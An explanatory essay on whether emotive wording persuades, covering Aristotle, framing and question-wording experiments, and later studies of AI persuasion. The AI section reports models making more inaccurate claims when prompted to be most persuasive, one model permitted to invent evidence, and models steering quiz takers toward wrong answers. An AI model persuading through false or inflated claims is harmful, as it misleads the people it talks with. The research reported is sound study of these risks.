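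Finally, an emotion can be fitting by luck. Imagine a tenant who enjoys causing alarm and shouts "Fire!" in the stairwell every few weeks without checking. One night there is a fire. His neighbours' fear fits the situation, but his shout was no evidence of a fire, because he would have shouted anyway. A writer's style can likewise arouse a fitting emotion without being evidence that the emotion fits. Aristotle says that people tend to believe a speaker who sounds angry about an outrage, because people sound angry when such things have happened. He calls this a false inference, since a speaker can easily sound angry whether or not the story is true. He adds that an emotional speaker makes the audience share his feelings even when his arguments have no substance.

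### Aristotle's complaint about matters outside the case

Defenders can take their replies to the last two objections from Aristotle. He begins the *Rhetoric* by complaining that earlier writers on the subject explained how to arouse prejudice, pity and anger but said nothing about proof. Moving a judge to anger or pity, he says, is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He praises the Areopagus, an Athenian court that forbade speakers to discuss anything outside the case.

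This seems to contradict Aristotle's later claim that arousing emotion is one of the proper means of persuasion. Dow (2007), in *A supposed contradiction about emotion-arousal in Aristotle's Rhetoric*, argues that Aristotle was criticizing the set pieces that teachers of rhetoric supplied for manipulating emotions, which did not depend on the facts of the case, rather than emotion as such. Aristophanes makes fun of such tactics in his comedy *The Wasps*, where a dog is on trial for stealing a cheese and his defender brings in the puppies to whimper, though they would be just as pitiful if their father were guilty.

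If Dow is right, Aristotle's complaint implies that an emotion belongs in an argument only if its grounds bear on the question the audience has to decide. Pity for the tenant is irrelevant when the jurors are deciding who started the fire, but it may be relevant when they consider how much compensation she should get. This rule deals with much of the worry about crowding out, though relevant emotions can still take up too much attention.

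Aristotle also has an answer to the problem of luck. He advises speakers to excite emotion at the end of a speech, once the audience clearly understands the facts and their importance. Macagno and Walton point out that he also counts it as a fallacy when an accuser rages about a crime without showing that the defendant committed it. Listeners who have already seen the evidence have grounds for their anger, so if it fits the facts, that isn't luck.

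A critic might answer that if the facts have to come first, the emotive words add nothing legitimate. The defender's best reply is that people can know a fact without giving it the weight it deserves, like the cold man in Stevenson's example who knew all about the poor and felt nothing for them. But Aristotle gives the critic some support. He says that in fairness speakers ought to rely on the bare facts, and that other things matter only because of the audience's defects. He says this about delivery, the use of the voice, and it is unclear how far he would extend it to emotion in general. He also explains how to make people out to be friends or enemies when they are neither, although he says elsewhere that speakers must not persuade people of what is wrong. The *Rhetoric* therefore gives good support to the claim that emotional speech can be part of a proof, but much less to the claim that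 it usually is.

### Why counting emotional words is not enough

An assessor who only counted emotional words would treat the neighbour's shout as more suspect than the landlord's message, and would get the same count whether or not the house was on fire.

| | "Get out or you'll burn to death!" | "A thermal event is affecting the stairs." |
|---|---|---|
| The stairs are on fire | A good warning | Dangerously misleading |
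| A radiator on the stairs is too hot | A false alarm | Vague but harmless |

The words in each column stay the same while the verdict changes, so counting the words can't settle the verdict. A count may still help an assessor decide where to start reading. She can then apply the test suggested by Noggle's account to each emotional passage and check whether the text gives the evidence readers need. In a fundraising letter, a vivid description of hunger is relevant to whether the reader should help, but it doesn't show that the charity would spend the money well.

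An assessor also has to check passages that a count of emotive words would miss. When a text uses a vague word such as "incident" or "adjustment", she can replace it with the most specific description that the known facts support. If the replacement would change what a reader feels or decides, the vague word concealed something important. She will often need another source for the facts, because a writer who uses a euphemism to mislead is unlikely to supply them.

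## Whether a change of words alone changes what people decide

Gary Curtis, in his review of Macagno and Walton's book, left the question of whether emotive language persuades anyone to experimental psychology. Pollsters and psychologists have been comparing wordings since at least the 1940s. They usually ask two randomly chosen groups the same question in different words, so any sizeable difference between the answers must come from the wording. It is much harder to show that both wordings gave people the same information. If they didn't, some people may have answered differently because one wording gave them a reason that the other did not.

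### Saving 200 people or letting 400 die

The most famous of these experiments uses hardly any emotive language. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

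Tversky and Kahneman called the two problems "effectively identical". They explained the reversal by *prospect theory*, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss counts for a little less than the one before. On this theory, the word "saved" leads people to take 600 deaths as the reference point, while the word "die" leads them to take no deaths. As a rough illustration, suppose the value of a gain or loss grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people is worth about 14 and a one-third chance of saving 600 about 8, so the certain option looks better. Losing 400 people counts as minus 20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 as about minus 16, so the gamble looks better.

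The effect is real but probably smaller than the original experiment suggested. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect in the same direction, about half as large (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, 2014).

Researchers disagree about whether the two versions carry the same information. A number in ordinary speech often means "at least", so a man who says he has £10 to lend may well have £12. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, the certain programme is better on average than the gamble, and choosing it is sensible. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, the certain programme is worse on average, and avoiding it is sensible. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), David Mandel found that most people did read the numbers this way. The framing effect vanished when he wrote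 "exactly 200" and "exactly 400".

Other researchers did not get this result. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson still found a strong effect when they added "exactly" in 2013, as did Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin when they made the numbers unambiguous in 2016. The original problem also includes an instruction to assume the scientific estimates are exact, which ought to discourage the "at least" reading. The ambiguity may therefore explain some people's choices, but is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

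The descriptions also differ in what they leave out. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble covers both outcomes. Anton Kühberger reported in 1995 that the effect disappeared when he added the missing outcome. Readers already had the information, since they could easily subtract 200 from 600, but they may not have thought about the other 400 people until someone mentioned them.

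The part of the effect that remains after these corrections gives Stevenson some support, because it suggests that wording can change a preference without changing what people believe about the outcomes. But it doesn't show that emotive charge is responsible. Prospect theory explains the reversal by a shift in the starting point from which people judge gains and losses, and would predict something similar for bets about money, where feelings about the word "die" play no part.

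### What the choice of a frame tells a listener

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue more generally that two descriptions can be true in exactly the same circumstances, yet speakers may tend to use them in different ones. For example, people more often call a glass "half empty" if it was full a little earlier. A listener who has noticed this pattern can infer from "half empty" that the glass used to hold more. On Sher and McKenzie's definition, two frames carry the same information only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to her choice from the speaker's choice between them.

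A reader can use ordinary probability to learn about people's expectations from the way a fact is worded. Suppose newspapers can report the same job cuts by writing that a firm "kept 360 of its 400 staff" or "dismissed 40 of its 400 staff", and they choose "kept" in 60% of cases where people had expected much heavier losses and in 20% of cases where people had expected none. A reader who began by thinking these two situations equally likely, and then reads "kept", should put the probability that people had expected much heavier losses at 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

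There is some direct evidence that people reason like this. *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?* (Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg, 2024) describes a 2017 study in which people rated a basketball player as more valuable when they read that he made 60% of his free throws than when they read that he missed 40%. The researchers linked the difference to people inferring that the speaker had chosen "makes" because the player was better than average, or "misses" because he was worse. People who knew a lot about professional basketball showed no framing effect, presumably because they could judge the figure without relying on the wording.

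Sher and McKenzie's argument applies less neatly to the disease problem. An official who says that a programme will save 200 people may be hinting that she recommends it, and someone who trusts her judgement has a reason to follow the hint. But the students were answering a questionnaire whose writers were not recommending anything, so the wording gave them no such reason. If they inferred a recommendation, their choice still came from a belief, as Macagno and Walton would expect, but the belief was mistaken.

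A dishonest speaker can also exploit this. A manager who knows that "kept 360" suggests heavier losses were expected can use the phrase when nobody expected any losses. Noggle's account would count this as manipulation, even though every figure the manager quotes is correct.

### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The largest effect of a loaded word on record comes from the General Social Survey, an American opinion poll that asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of things. Since 1984 it has put different wordings to randomly chosen parts of its sample. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, combined 15 surveys with about 29,300 respondents. The table gives the difference between two wordings in the percentage who said "too little", with a minus sign where the first wording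 got the lower percentage.

| First wording | Second wording | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 |
| Improving the condition of blacks | Assistance to blacks | +7.0 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | +6.4 |
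| The military, armaments, and defense | National defense | −0.7 |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 |

The gap for "welfare" stayed between 38 and 47 points in all 15 surveys. But a difference in tone doesn't always affect support. For example, people supported "the military, armaments, and defense" about as much as "national defense", although the first sounds more warlike.

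The wordings with large gaps often differ in meaning. "Solving the problems of the big cities" implies a solution, while "assistance to big cities" implies only money. "Halting the rising crime rate" presupposes that crime is rising, which was false for much of the 1990s. Its advantage over "law enforcement" fell from 12.8 points in 1984 to 4.6 points in 2004. Smith suggests that more people may have noticed the mistake as crime fell, though he adds that "law enforcement" may instead have come to sound better. The first explanation would fit Macagno and Walton's account, on which a word should lose its influence once the audience stops accepting what it assumes.

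The "welfare" example is harder to interpret. The Shanker Institute, an American education and labour research body, suggests in *Why Do Most Americans Support "Assistance To The Poor" But Oppose "Welfare"?* that some people regard welfare as only one kind of assistance to the poor. They could consistently want less money for cash benefits and more for, say, housing or job training, because the two questions mean different things to them.

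Associations with waste probably matter as well. *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (Smith, 1987) compared support for spending under each wording with people's other opinions. People who opposed spending on "welfare" tended to think their taxes were too high, while those who opposed spending on "the poor" were, if anything, slightly less likely to think so. Smith concluded that "welfare" makes people think of waste and bureaucracy much more than "the poor" does. None of the nine dictionaries he consulted recorded a negative connotation for "welfare".

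Smith also tested the idea, which Jason Stanley later made prominent, that the word "welfare" lowers support by calling up racial attitudes. People with more tolerant racial attitudes were more willing to spend on both welfare and the poor, and the association was about equally strong for the two wordings. Smith took this to show that racial connotations do not explain the gap. This is good evidence against the simplest version of Stanley's claim but not against every version, because the associations would also be equal if the word lowered support by a similar amount among tolerant and intolerant people. Truthout's *Why People Love Assistance to the Poor but Hate Welfare* attributes the gap to white Americans' racial attitudes. It reports that in 2014, 58% of white people thought the country spent too much on welfare, while 16% thought it spent too much on the poor. These figures confirm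 that the gap persists, but they are equally compatible with Smith's explanation.

A more recent poll, YouGov's *Government Welfare* (2024), changed the word but kept the recipients the same. It asked 1,110 American adults about the amount of government support for immigrants, students, the unemployed and other groups. Half of the respondents read the word "welfare" and half read "assistance", and their answers did not differ significantly. With roughly 555 people in each half, the poll could easily have missed a gap of five points, but a gap of 40 would have been unmistakable. One likely reading is that the phrase "the poor", which appears in only one of the General Social Survey's wordings, accounts for much of the gap in that survey. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two surveys also asked different questions in different decades.

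Suppose, though, that a respondent has long believed that poverty programmes waste money. He says that the government spends too much on "welfare", because the word reminds him of this belief, but too little on "assistance to the poor", because that phrase reminds him of hungry children. He believes the same things in both cases, and each answer rests on a relevant consideration. Neither Stevenson's account nor Macagno and Walton's quite fits him, because the wording changes which of his beliefs he consults, without bypassing them or giving him a new one. By Noggle's ideal of attending to the relevant beliefs, either wording is at fault because it reminds him of only some of his relevant beliefs.

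### Verbs for a car crash

In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students short films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped into", "hit" or "contacted" each other. According to Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer*, the average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour with "smashed" and 31.8 with "contacted", with the other verbs in between. In a second experiment, students who had read "smashed" were more likely to report a week later that they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none.

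The result is famous but has not replicated reliably. Holmes and colleagues list three attempts to repeat it, from 1978, 1988 and 2021, that found no effect, and others that found one only in some settings or age groups. FORRT's *Reconstruction of automobile destruction*, an entry in a database of replications, records another failure from 2017, in which people watched a collision in a hockey game. Holmes and colleagues then ran their own online experiments with 1,204 people. They compared "smashed" with "hit", and later with "contacted", the verb that drew the lowest speed estimates in the original study. Neither comparison produced a reliable difference in estimated speed, whether or not people had first written a description of the crash, as Loftus and Palmer's students did.

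They also asked what each verb would imply about a different accident. In the second experiment, people put the speed implied by "smashed" at 59 miles per hour on average, and by "contacted" at under 18. So people understand these verbs to describe very different speeds. Even a reliable effect on speed estimates could not show that a verb's emotional charge changes the estimates on its own, because someone who half remembers a crash and hears a questioner call it a smash has some evidence that it was a fast one.

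The people in these experiments who did give higher estimates after reading "smashed" tended to be those who had written shorter descriptions and, in the comparison with "contacted", those who saw less difference in severity between the two verbs. Holmes and colleagues suggest that people rely more on the wording when their memory is vague, and discount a verb that plainly doesn't match what they saw. These analyses were exploratory, so they need repeating. If the findings hold up, they and the basketball result both suggest that a loaded word has most influence on people who know little about the matter, and that an exaggerated one may fail to sway people who saw the event.

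Rolf Zwaan is preparing a large replication in about 20 languages, which may settle whether there is an average effect. In *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, he reports that Loftus now recalls that the students may have heard glass breaking, though they saw no broken glass. If so, the students who later reported broken glass were not relying on the verb alone.

The evidence that false details change what people remember is stronger than the evidence that a change of verb does. *The misinformation effect* (2026) reports a successful modern replication of a 1978 experiment by Loftus and colleagues, in which misleading information given after an event changed what people remembered of it. Part of the effect came from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment tested false claims, so it isn't evidence that people also absorb the tone of what they read.

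### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Two versions gave the same crime figures, but one called crime a wild beast preying on the city and the other called it a virus infecting the city. The researchers then asked what Addison should do. About three-quarters of those who read the beast version proposed enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, compared with just over half of those who read the virus version. The others mostly wanted social reform. When explaining their answers, most people pointed to the statistics and hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor.

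Both metaphors are alarming, but they suggest different causes of crime, which may explain the result better than a difference in favourable or unfavourable charge. A beast comes from outside and somebody has to catch it, while a virus spreads where conditions allow, so it makes sense to improve the conditions. Macagno and Walton could write out each suggestion as a claim and point out that the report gives no evidence for either. The case might fit even better with Camp's view that some words convey a perspective and not a list of claims, because readers could adopt a way of thinking about crime without ever accepting the sentence "crime has social causes".

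Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers (2014) doubted that the metaphors had an effect. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* they ran four experiments that added a version without either metaphor, and in two of them they also asked people for their preferences before they read the text. The metaphor made no difference. People favoured enforcement more after reading any version of the text about crime, including the plain one. The researchers could not have found this without the plain version or the earlier measurement.

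Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinion about crime had since shifted, and that researchers must recheck which measures people regard as enforcement and which as reform. With updated materials, they again found that metaphor had an influence. Their explanation may be right, but an effect that appears with one list of options and disappears with another is fragile. It gives little support to the idea that a well-chosen metaphor can lead a reader to a policy regardless of his other views.

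### Moral and emotional words on social media

William Brady and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*, studied what people share rather than what they think. They collected 563,312 Twitter messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted words, such as "hate", that appeared on both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words. Each additional such word was associated with about 20% more retweets, so a message with two would get about 44% more than a similar message with none.

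This study was observational. The writers chose their own words, and someone who writes "hate" is often reporting something different from someone who writes "disagree". People may therefore have passed on the messages because of the news in them rather than the wording. The researchers controlled for features such as a writer's follower count, but they could not hold the events being reported constant.

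Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, questioned even the correlation. They tested the model on several sets of messages, and it predicted retweets no better than an intentionally absurd model that counted the letters X, Y and Z. They argued that very large, messy datasets will yield statistically significant patterns for almost anything. Brady and Jay Van Bavel responded the same year with a pooled analysis of millions of messages and a preregistered replication, for which they published their analysis plan in advance. The average association they found was smaller than in 2017 but still positive.

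The reply makes it more likely that the pattern is genuine, but it cannot show that the words cause the sharing. Sharing is also different from being persuaded, since people also share messages they want their friends to laugh at. This is weak evidence for Stevenson's theory. It matters more to Klenk's, because a writer who has read these papers and adds "hate" to get retweets has chosen the word without considering what it shows readers.

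### An experiment with equal information

None of these studies varies the emotive charge of a text while keeping everything else the same. The closest is an experiment with "baby" and "fetus", which differ greatly in feeling but refer to the same thing in the questions it used. *The Effect of Question Wording on Attitudes toward Prenatal Testing and Abortion* reports that researchers tried both words in questions about what people would want after a prenatal test. They suspected that "fetus" would sound more abstract and impersonal, but found no significant difference in preferences about abortion. However, most people have firm views on abortion, and Stevenson expected persuasion to have little effect in such cases.

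A better test would first check with readers whether two wordings are equivalent, rather than leave that to the researchers' judgment. In the example of the firm that dismissed 40 staff, one group would read that it "dismissed" them and another that it "threw them onto the street". Both texts would state that everyone had three months' notice and six months' pay. Each group would then estimate the notice, the pay, how the firm broke the news and whether it had broken any promise. If the estimates differed, the researchers would add the missing facts to both texts and try again. They would keep only pairs of texts that gave readers the same picture of events but aroused clearly different feelings.

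Readers might still take the harsh phrase as a sign that the writer knew something damning, which is the inference Sher and McKenzie describe. The researchers could remove most of this inference by telling everyone that a coin toss had decided which of two phrases they would see, and checking that they believed this.

Only then would new groups read the texts and decide something, such as whether to sign a petition against the firm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55% signing, the researchers would need about 1,600 people for each wording, and nearly 10,000 to detect a difference of two points. They should choose a dispute on which most people have no settled view, then repeat the experiment with one on which most people do.

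If more people signed after reading the harsh phrase, Stevenson would have measured evidence, rather than invented examples, that a word's emotional charge can change a decision while beliefs stay the same. It would still be open whether the extra anger fitted what the firm did, which matters on both Noggle's account and Aristotle's. If the difference vanished once the facts were equal, it would be reasonable to conclude that loaded words persuade mainly by what they lead people to believe. The experiment might also end at the first stage, if readers kept finding different facts in the two texts however many details the researchers added. That would favour Macagno and Walton, because it would mean that people seldom encounter a word's emotional charge without also taking a factual claim from it.

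## Whether AI persuades by emotional wording or by information

An AI system can use loaded words, statistics, stories and flattery together within a few minutes of conversation, so any of them could be why a person changed their mind. Early studies examined only the texts. Carlos Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models Are as Persuasive as Humans, but How?*, found more moral language in models' arguments than in people's, but no clear difference in emotional content. Comparing texts this way can't show which features changed anyone's mind. To find that out, researchers have to make a model argue in different ways and measure the effect on people's opinions.

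### Eight ways of telling a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues did this with 19 models and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults. Each participant rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect of a conversation is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in points on that scale.

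The researchers gave the model one of eight instructions at random. The table compares each one with the basic instruction. It gives the average effect across all the studies, then the effect and the number of factual claims per conversation in the third study, which used the newest models.

| Instruction | Effect, all studies | Effect, third study | Claims, third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information: give facts and evidence | +2.3 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
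| Mixed: choose freely among the other strategies | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate: pile up arguments and rebut objections | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that similar people agree | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Basic: be as persuasive as you can | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling: tell moving personal stories | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the user's moral values | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
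| Deep canvassing: listen first, then argue gently | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |

The basic instruction shifted opinion by 8.3 points and the information instruction by 10.6, which is 27% more. Personal details about the user, such as age and politics, added less than half a point on average.

The instructions that relied most on feeling did no better than the basic one. The storytelling instruction called for "specific, emotional details", and the deep canvassing instruction included validating the user's emotions. This is evidence against the idea that AI persuades people mainly by stirring their emotions, but it does not test the effect of loaded words, because no instruction called for them. The debate instruction, which did fairly well, listed appeals to crisis and national greatness alongside cost-benefit analysis, so a successful conversation could still have been full of emotive language.

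The storytelling model was also at a disadvantage. It was instructed to describe someone it had recently spoken to online, although it had met nobody, and participants knew they might be talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that such strategies may work better for people than for machines.

The information instruction probably changed the tone as well as the content. The mixed instruction, which covers each of the other strategies, describes the information strategy as "building a logical case rather than using emotional appeals". If a calm tone makes a model seem trustworthy, some of the information instruction's success may have come from that tone.

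### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues explain most of these differences by *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. "The NHS waiting list has grown since 2019" would count as a claim, but "Patients deserve better" would not. An LLM extracted the claims, leaving out common knowledge, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

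Instructions that produced more claims tended to persuade more. The correlation was 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Across all combinations of model, training and instruction, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness. Among models that companies such as OpenAI had trained for general use, it accounted for 75%.

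These figures are imprecise because they come from only eight instructions. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anything from very weak to nearly perfect.

The rate of 0.3 points per claim also doesn't fit every comparison. In the third study, the information instruction produced about 17 more claims than the basic one. At that rate, it should have added about 5 points, but it added 2.8. The norms instruction produced nearly eight more claims than the basic one but was slightly less persuasive. Its claims may have given weaker reasons. For example, a person can check whether most of a town supports a new bypass, but that support is weak evidence that the bypass would reduce traffic.

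The opposite happened when the researchers used a second model to pick the reply most likely to shift opinion. Among the open models they had adapted for conversation themselves, this raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which would account for about a third of a point. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps better-chosen claims or more effective wording, but nobody has reported which.

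### Whether the claims do the persuading

Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, we can be confident that the information instruction caused both the extra claims and the extra persuasion. But we can't conclude that the claims caused the persuasion, because the instruction may also have made replies longer, calmer, more specific or more confident, and any of these could have helped.

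A more direct test is to stop a model from making factual claims. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for election candidates in three countries and for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. They found that the models relied on relevant facts and evidence and made little use of sophisticated psychological techniques. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both studies, reports that persuasion fell substantially when Lin and colleagues told a model not to use any factual claims.

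This is stronger evidence for the information explanation than a correlation would be, because the researchers directly changed whether the model could use facts. But a model that isn't allowed to mention facts has to argue about a candidate without saying what the candidate has done, and it may sound evasive. Voters could be reacting to the evasiveness as well as to the missing information.

Researchers can also test the explanation by limiting how much a model can write. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a leading international contest. The AI followed the information strategy and shifted opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and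 a half.

The researchers then capped the AI at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its advantage disappeared, and it tied with debaters who had spent about eight hours practising against it and studying what it would have said in their place. A 51-word reply has less room for facts, but also for stories, loaded words and rebuttals, so the result shows that the quantity of text matters but not which part of it matters most.

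The capped model still shifted opinion by nearly 10 points relative to the control group. This was about 70% of the unrestricted model's effect, with about a sixth of the words per reply, so a few sentences per reply were enough to produce most of the effect.

The coached debaters' results are consistent with the information explanation. After coaching, they made 54% more claims, but that was only 1.6 extra claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, these would have added half a point to their persuasiveness, too little for the experiment to detect. The measured rise was 1 point, which could easily be chance.

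In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had a model and paid human persuaders try to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. The model was more successful in both directions, which suggests that claims don't have to be true to persuade. Since the quiz takers could not tell from a persuasive message whether its answer was correct, they were probably responding to what looked like good reasons. The study did not separate the effect of the messages' content from that of their wording.

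Together, these studies make it likely that information is the main source of AI's persuasiveness in political conversation, at least for the models and instructions that researchers have tried. They don't show how the information persuades people. People may learn relevant facts and adjust their opinions accordingly, which would be rational persuasion. Or hearing many figures may make the model seem knowledgeable, so that people trust its conclusion without weighing the figures.

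Participants' reports don't settle whether information persuaded them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructions to the AI that left people feeling better informed also made it more persuasive, with a correlation of about 0.9. But people can feel informed after hearing things that are irrelevant or untrue. The pace of the conversations is also some reason for doubt, because it left people little time to examine the evidence. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information. A person would have had about 20 seconds per claim, including the time needed to read the reply and type an answer.

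### More persuasive and less accurate

An LLM with access to web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. The proportion fell when models were at their most persuasive:

- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, against 78% with the other instructions.
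- GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.
- The same March version of GPT-4o was about 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

To estimate how far someone could push this, the researchers looked at the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive. These shifted opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They contained 22.5 claims each, 30% of them inaccurate, while an average conversation contained 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. That works out to roughly seven inaccurate claims in each of the most persuasive conversations, compared with about one in an average conversation.

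Models can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Among open models with the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but not noticeably more persuasive. Particular ways of increasing persuasion seem to reduce accuracy, above all asking a model for more facts than it can reliably supply.

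The false claims may be a by-product of this demand and may add no persuasive power. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive. They also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, that it could make up evidence, and it persuaded no better than the same model with the ordinary information instruction. However, its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher, so the two versions hardly differed in accuracy. This comparison is too weak to support the statement in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that AIs are equally persuasive whether they are telling the truth or lying.

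Lin and colleagues also found that, in all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones. According to Nature Asia (2025), this happened even though the models were instructed to be truthful. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

It is unclear whether such conversations count as deception, because nobody told the models in these studies to lie, apart from the one model with permission to invent evidence. Klenk's account of manipulation fits better. A campaign that knows an instruction makes a third of a model's claims false, and uses it anyway because it wins votes, shows little concern about whether voters are seeing genuine reasons.

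The tests that follow from Stevenson's theory and from Macagno and Walton's would not detect the false statistics in these conversations. An assessor could replace every loaded word, and the statistics would remain. If she wrote out the hidden assumptions, she would find few, because the model's claims are explicit. She would have to check the facts to find the errors.

### Adding emotion to bad arguments

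Emotional wording might still do harm by making readers less critical. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner, Klenk and colleagues, 2025) tested this with arguments that were already fallacious. The paper treats emotion as separate from fallacy, because an emotion can be justified.

The study used short arguments from educational websites about logic, covering five common fallacies: generalising from too few cases, attacking the person, appealing to popularity, mistaking one thing for the cause of another, and arguing in a circle. Models then rewrote each argument to arouse one of six emotions, using one of four strategies. *Storytelling* added a personal anecdote, and *imagery* added a mental picture. *Vivid language* replaced plain words with sensory or charged ones, and *loaded words* replaced them with words with strong connotations, such as changing "People who don't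 like K-pop are racist" to "People who hate K-pop are racist".

The researchers first had human raters check rewrites from eight models. The raters found more emotional appeal in 94% of the rewrites and the same faulty reasoning in 89%. Vivid language often disrupted the reasoning, so the researchers dropped that strategy and kept the other three, along with four of the models.

The main experiment used 200 original arguments and 800 rewrites. Three people read each argument, named the emotion they felt most strongly, and rated how convincing it was from 1 to 5. They also chose which of the five fallacies it contained, or "none".

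The researchers scored the choice of fallacy with *F1*, a measure that combines two kinds of success. Suppose 40 arguments attack the person. Readers apply that label to 30 arguments and are right about 24. Their *precision*, the share of their labels that are correct, is 24 out of 30, or 0.80. Their *recall*, the share of the real cases they found, is 24 out of 40, or 0.60. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum:

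F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 ÷ (0.80 + 0.60) ≈ 0.69

Applying a label to everything lowers precision, and applying it only in the most obvious cases lowers recall, so a reader can't get a high score either way. Chen and colleagues report *macro F1*, the average of the scores for the different labels.

| Version | Macro F1 | Convincingness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | −0.031 |
| Imagery | 0.505 | 0.012 |
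| Loaded words | 0.473 | −0.072 |
| Storytelling | 0.468 | 0.096 |

The average F1 fell from 0.563 for the originals to about 0.48 for the rewrites, a relative drop of 14.5%. Readers called 86% of the rewrites fallacious, compared with 91% of the originals. Yet the rewrites were only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing than the originals. Convincingness is measured from each reader's average, so zero is a typical rating.

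The result for loaded words is the most useful one here because they come closer than imagery or storytelling to changing only an argument's emotional charge. Imagery and storytelling can also add reasons. For example, one original argued that ferrets must be wonderful pets because more and more people keep them, and the model added a description of a ferret darting joyfully around the room. That playfulness is some evidence that ferrets make good pets, whereas their popularity is poor evidence. Loaded words can also change the content a little, since "hate" conveys more than "don't like". Loaded words made fallacies harder to identify, about as much as stories did, but readers found the arguments slightly less convincing than the originals.

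The ratings also suggest that emotional wording might persuade indirectly, by making fallacies harder to notice. Readers rated arguments in which they found no fallacy about one standard deviation more convincing than arguments in which they found one. The rewrites led them to label about five more arguments in every hundred as free of fallacies. If the rewrites persuaded only by hiding fallacies, the average rating should have risen by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is close to the 0.04 that Chen and colleagues found. The arithmetic is rough and the match may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that emotional wording works mainly by weakening scrutiny.

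Readers' performance varied with the emotion they felt. They scored 0.283 on arguments that made them feel fear, 0.337 on those that made them sad, 0.437 when they felt nothing in particular, and 0.528 when they felt enjoyment. They rated arguments as more convincing when they felt any of these three emotions. Fear may have distracted readers from the faulty reasoning, but readers who had already accepted an alarming argument would also be more likely to feel afraid. We can't separate these two explanations using these comparisons.

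### How much the emotion study can support

The arguments were short textbook examples that most readers found very weak, with 59% of ratings at 1 out of 5. Emotional wording may add little to an argument that hardly anyone would accept but much more to a plausible one. Real arguments are also longer, and their faults are usually harder to identify.

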